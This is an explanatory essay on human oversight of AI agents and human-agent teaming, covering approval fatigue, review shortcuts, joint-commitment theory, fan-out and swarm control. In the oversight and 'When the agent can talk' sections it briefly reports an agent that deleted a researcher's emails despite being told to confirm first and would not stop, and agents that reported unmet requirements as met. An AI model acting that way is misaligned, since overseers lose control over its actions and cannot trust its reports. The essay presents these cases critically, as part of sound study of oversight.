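Another group first set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the group that decided on everything. Setting rules may make people feel safer, but the experiment did not test this. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned all the later recruits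 to the group with rules.

Some of these approvals were probably sincere. Of the people who decided on everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. The 59.6% therefore reflects people's preferences as well as their attention.

### Stopping the action in time

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm with her before acting. It began to delete messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was part of the model's input, and nothing forced the model to follow it. A checkpoint in a proxy is more reliable because it holds the action back until a person approves it, whatever the model does.

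A person on the loop has to notice a problem while there is still time to act. The dispatcher can call back a robot that has taken a wrong turn, but not an email that an agent has sent. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface, and only 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and the company could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

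### How experienced developers oversee agents

Nobody can check everything, so it matters what people choose to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. These developers set limits before starting an agent, for example by listing things it must never delete. They planned the work with the agent, sometimes writing the hardest piece of code themselves, and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Some found that correcting it midway did not get it back on track, so they stopped it and started again.

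Review was the part they discussed most, and they had developed four shortcuts for it:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, summaries and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know, such as an unfamiliar programming language.

Each shortcut replaces a long check with a short one, and works as long as the short check catches the mistakes the long one would. It misses silent defects, where the tests pass but the code is wrong. Trusting the agent in an area the developer doesn't know well is riskier still, because the developer has no independent way to notice a mistake. One developer gave the same task to two agents and had more confidence when they agreed. This helps only if the agents make different mistakes, and agents built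 on similar models may not, just as seven Waymo cars with the same software drove between the same cones.

Developers also put in more effort when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would rely on, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read.

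Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it seem unnecessary to watch the agents and manageable to review their work. Agents now often complete tasks that would take a person a day or more, so a developer who skims the result could miss much more.

### The moral crumple zone

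When a harmful action gets through, the person who approved it may take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure despite having little control over it, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

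One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly practised, and they stalled the aircraft. The pilots made fatal errors, but they made them in the situation Bainbridge had described, where automation leaves the hardest part of the job to people who are out of practice because of it.

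The pharmacist is in a similar position. If he approves a wrong dose in the two-hundredth request of the week, the hospital's records show his name and the time, but not that the screen left out the earlier deliveries or that twenty other requests were waiting. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users already bear almost all the burden of oversight. Companies tell them to double-check an AI system's work but give them few means to do so.

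The person sometimes deserves the blame, and the five conditions help in judging how much. A pharmacist who had the facts, the knowledge and the time, and could have refused without trouble, is responsible for not looking. If several conditions were missing, more of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the checkpoint and set the pharmacist's workload.

### Asking rarely and at the right moments

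Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence and reply that it counts only against asking people too often. On this view, an agent should work alone most of the time and ask when a person's judgement would change the outcome. Anthropic takes this position and describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

Its usage data partly support the reply. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

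Frequent interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance, though, because users who approve each step have less need to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. More automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean growing trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. The usage data also omit problems that nobody noticed.

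*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who tires, and finds that sending the reviewer more actions to check can make a system less safe. It compares a guard that sends five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. For example, suppose the five actions include 60% of the dangerous ones and a fresh reviewer catches 80% of those. The system then stops 48% of the dangerous actions. If the five hundred include all of the dangerous actions but the exhausted reviewer catches only 10%, the system stops 10%. But if the first guard chooses badly and its five actions include only 10% of the dangerous ones, the system stops 8%, which is less than with the second guard.

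So the reply depends on how well the system chooses when to ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking when an action is irreversible, affects other people, costs a lot or is new in this context, or when the agent is unsure what the user wants. By this standard, a morphine delivery always needs approval and a linen delivery almost never does. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person. Once the agent has finished everything else, whether it should search or ask depends on how many searches have failed. An agent that succeeds on its own leaves the person more attention for other agents.

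Software can also do the choosing, but it makes mistakes. In tests of Yan's proxy, a language model sorted tools by what they could do, and a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6% of them. In August 2026 it became the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. When it blocks something, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking for approval each time. Auto mode is strong evidence that software can catch obviously dangerous commands better than a person clicking through requests, but it is weaker evidence for human oversight because the software does most of the catching.

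Yan's experiment tested the reply more directly. For a third group of participants, a language model decided which of the assistant's 18 actions needed approval. It chose ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, so these participants answered fewer questions but still decided on every important action. They blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than participants who decided on all 18, so asking selectively did not make people more willing to refuse. However, eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and in Anthropic's test the refusal rate was lowest after fifty. Asking rarely may therefore help more over a full working day than it did in Yan's experiment, which took participants about eleven minutes.

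## What makes a person and a machine a team

The pharmacist who approves morphine deliveries affects what the robots do, but few people would call him their teammate. To draw this line, many researchers start from a definition that O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues gave in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2022), a review of 76 empirical studies. It requires at least one person, one autonomous agent and three conditions:

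- **Distinct role:** the agent has tasks of its own. Software that only relays a nurse's orders has none.
- **Interdependence:** the members need one another's work to reach a common goal. A nurse and a robot that mows the hospital lawn do not.
- **Agency:** the agent directs some of its own behaviour. A pump that runs at the rate the nurse sets does not.

Agency comes in degrees, and the definition does not specify how much a team needs. The review's abstract requires "a degree" of self-government, while McNeese, one of the review's authors, requires a significant degree in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Definitions, Debates, and Directions*, give the example of a pilot who sets a heading on the autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, but who would probably hesitate to fly a dangerous mission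 beside a drone that decides for itself when to help. Both machines follow algorithms, so Lyons and colleagues conclude that the boundary between automation and autonomy depends partly on who is judging.

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, borrow four kinds of interdependence from the psychology of human teams. Dependence is pooled if members contribute separately to one result, as when a porter and a robot serve different wards. It is sequential if one member must finish before another can start, as when the robot can't leave until the pharmacist approves. It is reciprocal if two members take turns giving each other work, as when the nurse and a robot hand each other errands, and intensive if everyone works on the problem together. The definition does not specify which kinds count. If pooled dependence is enough, almost every workplace with a robot has a human-agent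 team.

Researchers have used the word "team" loosely. Hughes and Habli found 252 papers that discussed human-AI teaming, but excluded 111 of them because they used the phrase only to mean the performance of a system that included people and AI. They sorted the 53 papers with suitable experiments into five types of team, which differ in features such as leadership and communication. In one type, for example, a person and a face-recognition program decide whom to let into a building. In another, two people and an AI fly a reconnaissance mission.

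*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 86 papers, all read in full. Of the 27 studies of one person with one AI, 14 used the vocabulary of teams or collaboration, as did 20 of the 23 studies of groups of people. Only 20 of the 86 papers made clear who could see the AI's output. Shi and colleagues picked the papers for variety, so these shares do not describe the whole field. Because the same vocabulary appears in both kinds of study, a finding about "trust in human-AI teams" may concern one doctor's reliance on a program or several colleagues' confidence in each other.

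### Joint intentions and the duty to tell

These three conditions fit many arrangements but leave out something that people expect of a teammate. One candidate for what is missing comes from the theory of joint intentions. Cohen and Levesque wrote in *Teamwork* (1991) that ordinary traffic involves no teamwork, however well the drivers coordinate, but that drivers travelling in convoy do act as a team.

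*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) examines how driving in a convoy differs from driving in ordinary traffic. Driver A leads, and B follows until B knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do this as long as the other does, and both know it. A then realises that he does not know where B lives. His goal is impossible, so he rationally drops it, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. The arrangement can fail even when both drivers are considerate. If B pulls over because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on, and B may foresee this and be afraid to pull over.

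An agent is committed to a goal $p$, such as "the linen is on the ward", if it believes that $p$ is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that $p$ has come true or never will. This definition cannot be extended to two agents just by replacing "believes" with "mutually believe", meaning that both believe it, both believe that the other does, and so on. One partner can discover privately that the goal is impossible, and must then drop it although the two do not yet mutually believe that it is impossible.

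Levesque and colleagues therefore require something weaker of each partner. Write $B_x$ for "$x$ believes that", $G_x$ for "$x$ wants it to come about that", $M$ for "$x$ and $y$ mutually believe that", and $N$ for the statement that $p$ will never be true. Agent $x$ has a weak goal if

$$(\neg B_x p \wedge G_x p)\ \vee\ (B_x p \wedge G_x M p)\ \vee\ (B_x N \wedge G_x M N).$$

Agent $x$ has a weak goal to achieve $p$ if it is still pursuing $p$, or if it believes that $p$ is achieved or impossible and wants both partners to know this. The partners have a joint commitment if they mutually believe that $p$ is not yet true and that both want it, and if they keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal until they agree that $p$ is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing.

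A duty to communicate follows from this definition. Suppose the nurse is taking blood samples to the laboratory for a robot while the robot fetches his linen, and a broken lift stops the robot. A robot that merely works alongside him can cancel the errand and go to charge its battery, but a teammate has to tell him. The nurse has the same duty, so if he finds linen in a cupboard, he must tell the robot before it crosses the building unnecessarily. In return, each can keep working without checking on the other. Levesque and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why contracts specify concrete deliverables, since the other party must be able to see that the work is done.

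Sending a message fulfills the duty only if the partners come to mutually believe its content. A message that arrives too late does not fulfill it. In simulations by Paliskara and colleagues, for example, special food requests reached the paying agent only after it had paid.

The theory also assumes that partners can always reach each other, and it ignores the time and attention that reporting takes. Suppose the twelve robots make 20 trips each per day and 1% of trips fail. If the robots report every outcome, the staff get 240 messages a day, of which only two or three report a failure. The staff and robots could agree that silence means success, but a robot with a dead battery is silent too, so someone or something must also watch for robots that have stopped sending signals. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) describe a harder case, in which a navy crew hunts mines with a swarm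 of underwater vehicles. The vehicles can barely communicate once they dive, so the partners have to agree beforehand on what each will do if something unexpected happens.

### Shared plans and shared knowledge

A joint commitment keeps partners together but does not divide the work between them. SharedPlans theory focuses on that division. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) uses the example of Kate and Dan, who make dinner together. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert jointly. Neither needs to know the other's recipe in detail, but both have to know how they will make the dessert, and they cannot both use the same pan at once.

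A group has a collaborative plan, according to Grosz and Kraus, if its members

1. mutually believe in some way of doing the task, which may still be incomplete;
2. each intend that the group do it, and that their partners succeed in their parts;
3. have plans, alone or together, for the parts.

Unlike a caterer who happens to be using the same kitchen, Dan intends that Kate succeed. He cannot intend to make her appetiser, since that is her job, but he can intend that it turn out well, and so he leaves her the pan or tells her that the oven runs hot. An earlier version of the theory, by Grosz and Sidner, lacked this commitment, and Levesque and colleagues had criticised it for letting driver A abandon the convoy. Grosz and Kraus's revised theory differs in form from that of Levesque and colleagues, but in both a teammate cares about more than its own part. Grosz and Kraus offer theirs as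 a specification for building agents and do not claim that it fully describes how people collaborate.

Partners also need common ground, the knowledge that they share and know they share. Showing everyone the same screen does not create it. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned to make sure, and the call made the event common ground.

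A shared mental model covers more and changes more slowly. It consists of compatible ideas about the equipment, the task, each member's strengths and weaknesses, and who does what. Members need to know enough to predict one another, but Lyons and colleagues point out that they need not all know the same things, since a team would have little need for several members if everyone knew everything. Good human teams use these predictions to send information before anyone asks for it. In simulated drone missions that Lyons and colleagues review, teams with a synthetic member did this less than all-human teams.

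In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat the shared model as something partners constantly renegotiate. They find that most studies try to correct people's picture of the agent, for instance through explanations or confidence scores, while fewer examine how an agent should correct its picture of the person. The agent's picture can also be wrong, for example when a robot treats a nurse as free while he is with a dying patient.

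### Ten challenges

In 2004 Klein and colleagues turned such ideas into a list of what machines would have to do. They started from joint activity among people, which requires that the participants can predict and redirect one another, maintain common ground, and enter into a "Basic Compact". This is an agreement, usually unspoken, to work together, to repair misunderstandings and to signal before dropping out. To be a team player, an automated agent would have to:

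1. keep to such a compact, and signal when it cannot;
2. model the intentions and actions of the other participants;
3. be predictable, and able to predict others;
4. accept direction;
5. make its own status and intentions obvious;
6. notice and interpret the signals of others;
7. negotiate goals;
8. plan together with others and treat every plan as provisional;
9. help direct attention to what matters, without flooding people;
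10. help keep the cost of coordination down.

Some of these requirements conflict. The more an agent adapts to its operator, the harder it is to predict, and the operator may then stop adapting to it. Signals make an agent's status clear, but each one takes attention. Klein and colleagues give the example of ice forming on one wing. An autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing, until it nears the limit of what it can correct and hands over an aircraft already in trouble. An alarm at a fixed threshold goes off too early on some flights and too late on others, whereas a human co-pilot would mention that the controls were getting heavy.

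The compact is looser than a joint commitment. Klein and colleagues extend it to motorway drivers, each of whom wants only their own safe journey. Cohen and Levesque deny that traffic involves teamwork, and Gal and Grosz say that a driverless car and the people around it are not a team because they share no overarching goal. The ten challenges can therefore matter for a robot that is not part of a team, such as one moving along a corridor. A Waymo car that misses the meaning of a patrol car's manoeuvre fails the sixth challenge whether or not it is on a team with the police.

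### The person in the loop and the teammate

Put beside the approval checkpoint, these theories show where the two roles part:

| | Person in the loop | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| **Who starts an exchange?** | The system, at set points | Either side |
| **What may the person change?** | The action under review, and sometimes its details | The goal, the plan and the division of work, which the agent may also question |
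| **Who adapts to whom?** | The person fits in with the system's timing and questions | Each adjusts to the other |
| **Who notices whose errors?** | The person looks for the system's errors | Each looks out for the other's |
| **What happens when the person is absent?** | The action waits | The others reassign the work or cover for the person, as far as they are able and allowed |

The pharmacist belongs in the left-hand column. Requests come to him, he approves or alters one delivery at a time, and if he is away, the morphine is not delivered until he returns. This arrangement is sensible for morphine, because a hospital that wants a second person to check dangerous drugs does not want the robots to cover for him. The table is therefore not a ranking.

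The nurse belongs mostly on the right. He and the robots both propose trades, either can decline, and if an emergency calls him away, the robot can take the blood samples itself. But no robot notices his mistakes yet. To do that, a robot would have to compare the tubes he picks up with the list of samples and tell him when one is missing.

It is hard to say whether the dispatcher and the robots are a team. She starts exchanges with them, and they may call her when they get stuck. She can change routes and priorities for the whole fleet, and the robots keep working when she leaves her desk. But they adapt to her far more than she adapts to them, and if she sends two of them to a closed ward, they will go.

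### Is supervision teamwork?

Sun and colleagues count both supervisory control and teleoperation as teaming, so by their definition the dispatcher is in a team. Teleoperation does not meet even the undemanding definition by O'Neill and colleagues, because the robot has almost no agency.

Supervisory control meets that definition. The robots have their own tasks and choose their own routes, the dispatcher relies on them for deliveries, and they rely on her when something blocks their way. Stricter definitions exclude the dispatcher and her robots. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, with some social bond. A fuller definition that Hughes and Habli quote also requires changing roles, mutual sharing of intentions and trust.

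Being in charge of robots does not stop a person from being their teammate, since human teams have captains. The psychological scheme that Hughes and Habli use distinguishes a leader who is a member of the team from a manager outside it, and both are common. Measuring how autonomous the robots are does little to show whether they and the person are a team. In the experiment *Teammates Instead of Tools*, one person worked with four agents that detected objects on a mission. At the lowest of four levels of autonomy, the person decided whether each object was friendly, neutral or hostile. At the second level the agents suggested an answer, at the third they marked one for the person to confirm, and at the fourth they marked one that stood unless the person changed it. The person did less at each step up, but always either classified objects or checked the agents' classifications, and no agent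 checked the person's.

The duty to tell is a better test. If a robot that receives an impossible order reports why, and the dispatcher tells the robots when she drops a goal they are working towards, the two sides can rely on each other in a way the convoy drivers could not. If she only clicks on dots to move the robots, she is using a fleet. Supervisory control can take either form. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a version of the team, in which drones guard a small military base, plan their own flights, decide what to send to the commander and call on him when they cannot cope. They present teaming as a way for people to keep meaningful control over autonomous systems, but on a quiet night the commander knows little about the situation until he must decide.

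### Can a machine be a teammate at all?

Some researchers think that looking for the right test is a mistake, because machines cannot or should not be teammates. In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that they cannot. Their case has roughly this form:

1. To succeed in a team, a member needs humanlike mental models and a sense of self.
2. Robots have neither.
3. People will find a partner without them untrustworthy and reject it.
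4. So robots will not succeed as teammates, and designers should find other ways to organise groups of people and robots.

Defenders of teaming mostly attack the first premise. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) argues that critics confuse "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". Teammates of humans only have to cooperate with people on interdependent problems. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) adds that members of a team, whether human or mixed, need not be equal in ability, responsibility or authority. The formal theories partly support this reply. They require beliefs, goals and a disposition to report for a joint commitment, and Levesque and colleagues note that their "his" can be read as "its" for robots. But the theories do not show that this disposition would be reliable in a machine with no stake in the outcome.

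The third premise is a prediction, and the evidence on it is mixed. According to Lyons and colleagues, about a third of workers asked about a technology they considered intelligent called it a teammate. That contradicts wholesale rejection, but two thirds did not call it one, and *From testbeds to high-stakes work* finds that people tend to see an AI as a subordinate and often find work with it less meaningful than work with a person. Whether workers call a machine a teammate is also weak evidence of whether it would warn them that it had failed.

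The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the teammate metaphor because of its effect on design. He thinks it encourages engineers to imitate human abilities instead of exploiting what computers do differently, and that it blurs who is responsible, because a team shares its decisions. He would rather have "supertools", which combine high automation with high human control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) argues that designing for teammates leads towards conversation and shared agency, while designing supertools leads towards predictable behaviour and clear responsibility.

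The premise about engineers' habits is plausible, but testing it would require comparing what design teams build under the teammate and tool metaphors. Much of the research on teaming also doesn't fit it. Klein and colleagues want machine teammates to be predictable and directable, and Shneiderman wants the same of tools. If designers followed Klein and colleagues' list, their teammates might be fairly similar to Shneiderman's tools.

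Responsibility is the more serious issue. A human teammate who makes a fatal mistake can lose a job or a licence, but a robot can't, so some person has to answer for its share of the work. Calling the robot a tool doesn't settle who that person is. An autopilot is clearly a tool, yet the pilots of Air France Flight 447 took much of the blame for a failure that the autopilot's design had helped to cause. Hospitals need to write down who answers for a robot's decisions, whether they call it a teammate or a tool.

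### When the agent can talk

Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation existing or on the horizon could fully enter into a Basic Compact. At best, they thought, agents might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking words literally, anticipating poorly and missing nuance. Much of that description no longer fits LLM agents. They follow loosely worded requests, explain a plan, ask what a person meant and propose a different goal, which helps with several of the ten challenges. They also increasingly start exchanges themselves, while machines in the left-hand column of the table do so only at set points. Groom and Nass's second premise is therefore much less secure for mental models than it was in 2007. Conversation is poor evidence about whether an agent has a sense of self, but the duty to tell does not obviously require one.

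Agents still do not reliably keep the compact. Some have reported a requirement as met when it was not, and one began deleting a researcher's messages even though she had told it to confirm with her first. Such agents can describe a teammate's duties fluently. An agent that breaks the compact while talking as if it were keeping it is harder to work with than a silent machine, because the person has stopped checking.

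An agent's fluent talk also leads people to assume that they share common ground with it. A porter who worked on a ward last week knows what a nurse means by "the usual for bay four". An agent may know, ask, or make a reasonable but wrong guess, and the wrong guess can sound the same as a correct answer. Van Diggelen and colleagues observe that conversation works badly when speakers assume knowledge that their listeners lack. Wang and colleagues similarly report that humanlike behaviour in agents draws people in but also raises expectations that the agents then fail to meet.

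The vocabulary has not become stricter with the new agents. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of collaboration between people and LLM agents: delegation, where the person gives instructions at the start; supervision, where the person monitors and corrects; cooperation, where they pool efforts towards an agreed goal; and coordination, where they fit their separate actions together. Someone who hands over a task and leaves is therefore collaborating, just like someone who works on it alongside the agent. By the tests above, an agent that is handed a task and left to do it is a contractor. Grosz and Kraus treat contracting out separately for this reason. Kate and Dan may hire someone to redo their floors without making him a partner in the renovation.

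### What researchers have studied

Most of what researchers know about human-agent teams concerns the middle of a team's life. Wang and colleagues reviewed 133 studies from 2007 to 2024, all with human participants and all from venues in human-computer interaction. They sorted the work into four phases, adapted from a theory of how human teams develop:

| Phase | What has to happen | How much research |
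|---|---|---|
| **Formation** | Members accept the team and its goals | Little |
| **Task and role development** | Each member learns a role and becomes competent in it | Much |
| **Team development** | Members coordinate, rely on each other appropriately and cover for each other | Much |
| **Improvement** | The team lasts, shares leadership and adapts to new tasks | Little |

The gap at the beginning exists partly because of how laboratory studies are set up. An experimenter who tells participants to work with an agent on a task has already formed the team and chosen its goal, so the study cannot show whether they would have accepted either. In the hospital, a nurse can ignore the robots' offers, and whether he does may matter more than how well the trades work once he takes part.

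The gap in the last phase has a simpler cause, since a one-hour session is too short for a team to get there. Wang and colleagues add that even human teams rarely reach this phase. Yet several of the conditions above take time to meet. Teammates build shared mental models through repeated work, and a partner shows that it keeps the compact by keeping it over time, including when the work goes badly. Single-session studies can test whether an agent reports a failure, but not whether people still read its reports after six months.

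The reviewed studies also cover people delegating to agents more than agents delegating to people. In one experiment, people performed better and were more satisfied when agents passed them tasks the agents were unsure of, whether or not people knew that an agent was assigning the tasks. Few studies let both sides delegate, and most of those concerned creative work such as drawing. There is therefore little direct evidence for the nurse's trades, in which either partner can offer work to the other.

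Wang and colleagues searched broadly, using words such as "user", "algorithm" and "collaboration" as well as "human-agent teaming", and accepted studies of pairs of one person and one agent. They excluded studies of people merely using an AI tool but included some on decision-support systems, so some of the 133 studies probably concern arrangements closer to the pharmacist's than to the nurse's. Few studies looked at one person with several agents, and those mostly treated the agents as part of the technical infrastructure rather than as separate team members.

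## One person and many agents

The nurse deals with one robot at a time, but the dispatcher has twelve and cannot watch the other eleven while she helps one. Two may get stuck at once, and a robot she sends out of one corridor may block the next. If the agents are programs built on language models, she may also see their work only through another agent's summary. She first needs to know how many agents she can handle.

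### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can direct at once without loss of performance. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives it from what a single robot does when nobody attends to it. The simplest robot in the paper drives in the direction the user sets until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get it working well again.

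Each robot therefore takes up a share $IT/(IT+NT)$ of the person's time. The number of such shares that fit into all of the person's time is

$$FO = \frac{IT+NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

Suppose each hospital robot works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help. Each robot takes a fifth of the dispatcher's time, so she can handle $12/3 + 1 = 5$ robots. To handle all twelve, she would need robots that work alone for 33 minutes, or a way to help each one in just over a minute.

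This assumes that the robots take turns. In practice two will need her at once, and people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so one robot has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time WT:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

If each robot also waits 3 minutes for attention, the dispatcher can handle $12/6 + 1 = 3$ robots. A weakness of the new formula is that waiting time depends on the number of robots, so a wait measured with five would probably be shorter with three. Cummings and Mitchell call the result an upper limit, not a prediction. A cruder rule gives a similar answer here. Studies they cite found that people perform much worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time, and the dispatcher would be busy 60% of the time with three robots and 80% with four.

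In a test of this idea, 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to change plans when something unexpected happened. On average, drones waited 82 seconds while the operator dealt with them, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. Including these waits cut the estimated number of drones one operator could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped.

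The 36% came from the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its operators became so absorbed in fixing predicted problems that they overlooked real ones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The large share of unnoticed problems is more informative. It suggests that the dispatcher would gain more from a clear signal that a robot needs her than from faster controls.

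Interaction time is hard to measure because a person can be thinking about a robot without touching any controls. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a person more robots than they can use and counting how many stay active on average. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood solve the equation for interaction effort, using the measured fan-out.

A high fan-out is not always an improvement. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time is longer even though it gets less done. A robot given instructions in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing those instructions could take longer than steering the robot.

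### Agents that depend on one another

The formula also assumes that the agents are alike and that their tasks are separate. Suppose two robots push a large box, one at each corner. When the operator corrects one, the box turns and the other needs correcting, and then the first again. If every intervention causes $k$ further ones on average, a single problem leads to

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

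interventions. With $k = 1/2$, the dispatcher's 3 minutes become 6, and her fan-out falls from five to about three. Once $k$ reaches 1, she never finishes, even with two robots.

Delays also spread between agents that depend on each other. If the worker agent that collects one supplier's prices stalls, the agent that writes the comparison has to wait, although nothing is wrong with it. Physical robots also get in each other's way. Olsen and Goodrich point out that many robots starting from one corner will collide, so adding more robots stops helping before the person is overloaded.

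Dependence between robots sometimes helps. If a robot with spare room picks up the load of one that has broken down, the dispatcher may never hear of the problem, and the neglect time of the whole group rises. Tests of one robot alone would reveal neither effect, so they cannot show how many cooperating robots she can manage.

### Steering a swarm

Another way out is to stop directing agents one by one. Sycara (2016), in a lecture on human control of robot teams, reserves the neglect-time model for cases where the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, and treats swarms separately. The robots in a swarm follow simple rules about their neighbours, such as "keep your distance" and "match their direction". The operator commands the group as a whole, which can take about the same effort for 200 robots as for 20. There are several ways to do it:

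- **Choosing a leader.** The operator steers one robot, or a few, and the others follow because their rules make them copy their neighbours.
- **Setting a region.** The operator marks an area that attracts the robots or that they must avoid, and each works out its own way there or around it.
- **Changing a rule.** The operator switches the whole swarm from, say, spreading out to flocking, or changes a number such as the distance the robots keep.

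A command to a leader takes time to spread. Suppose a leader and two other robots, B and C, are heading north, at 0 degrees, and the operator turns the leader east, to 90 degrees. B can detect the leader and C, while C can detect only B. At each step, B and C each average their own direction with those of the robots they can detect. After one step, B faces 30 degrees and C still faces 0. After three steps, B is at 48 degrees and C at 28. If the operator gives no further commands, both will approach 90 degrees.

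An operator who looks at C after three steps may think the command has failed and order a sharper turn, which sends the swarm past its target. An early command can also do lasting damage. Suppose the twelve hospital robots pass orders on by short-range radio and are still gathering at the lift when the dispatcher orders them to the basement. The order reaches only the six that have arrived, and when they leave, the rest lose contact. If the dispatcher had waited two minutes, all twelve would have reached the basement sooner.

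Phillip Walker and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University named this effect "neglect benevolence" in 2012, meaning that a swarm can do better if the operator leaves it alone for a while before giving a new command. This contradicts the assumption behind fan-out that an agent's performance only declines while nobody attends to it. In a 2015 experiment, Sasanka Nagavalli and colleagues had people redirect a simulated swarm that was changing from one shape to another, and compared their timing with the best possible. People learned to come close to the best moment, and they did better with a display that made it easy to see how far the robots had converged, which a map of the robots' positions does not necessarily show.

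### A hundred robots in a mock city

The best-known field test of one person commanding a large swarm came from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It began in 2017 and aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 flying and driving robots in cities. Raytheon BBN, a contractor, reported that a single operator controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones at the programme's last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

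Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues measured how hard that team's swarm commander had to work. The commander chose ready-made tactics, such as watching a building, on a virtual-reality display, and software picked the vehicles and their routes. An algorithm used data from body sensors to estimate the commander's cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical workload. The researchers reported in a 2023 paper that the estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. They concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots of different types on real missions.

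By the fan-out formula, a person who needed 3 minutes for each of 100 robots would need each robot to work alone for almost five hours. The commander avoided this by not dealing with most of the robots individually. However, the evidence comes from one team's trained personnel at one exercise, and other people handled the vehicles on the ground. Finishing a mission while often overloaded is also a lower standard than directing the agents without loss of performance, so the study does not establish a fan-out of 100.

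### Whom to address in a team of LLM agents

A user of LLM agents can also command the whole group by writing to the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but stumble when they meet as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. So an orchestrator helps the agents as well as the user. But it is harder to correct a single worker's part of the job. If the user tells the orchestrator about the mistake, it may change parts that were fine, and if the user corrects that part directly, the other workers may keep following the old plan.

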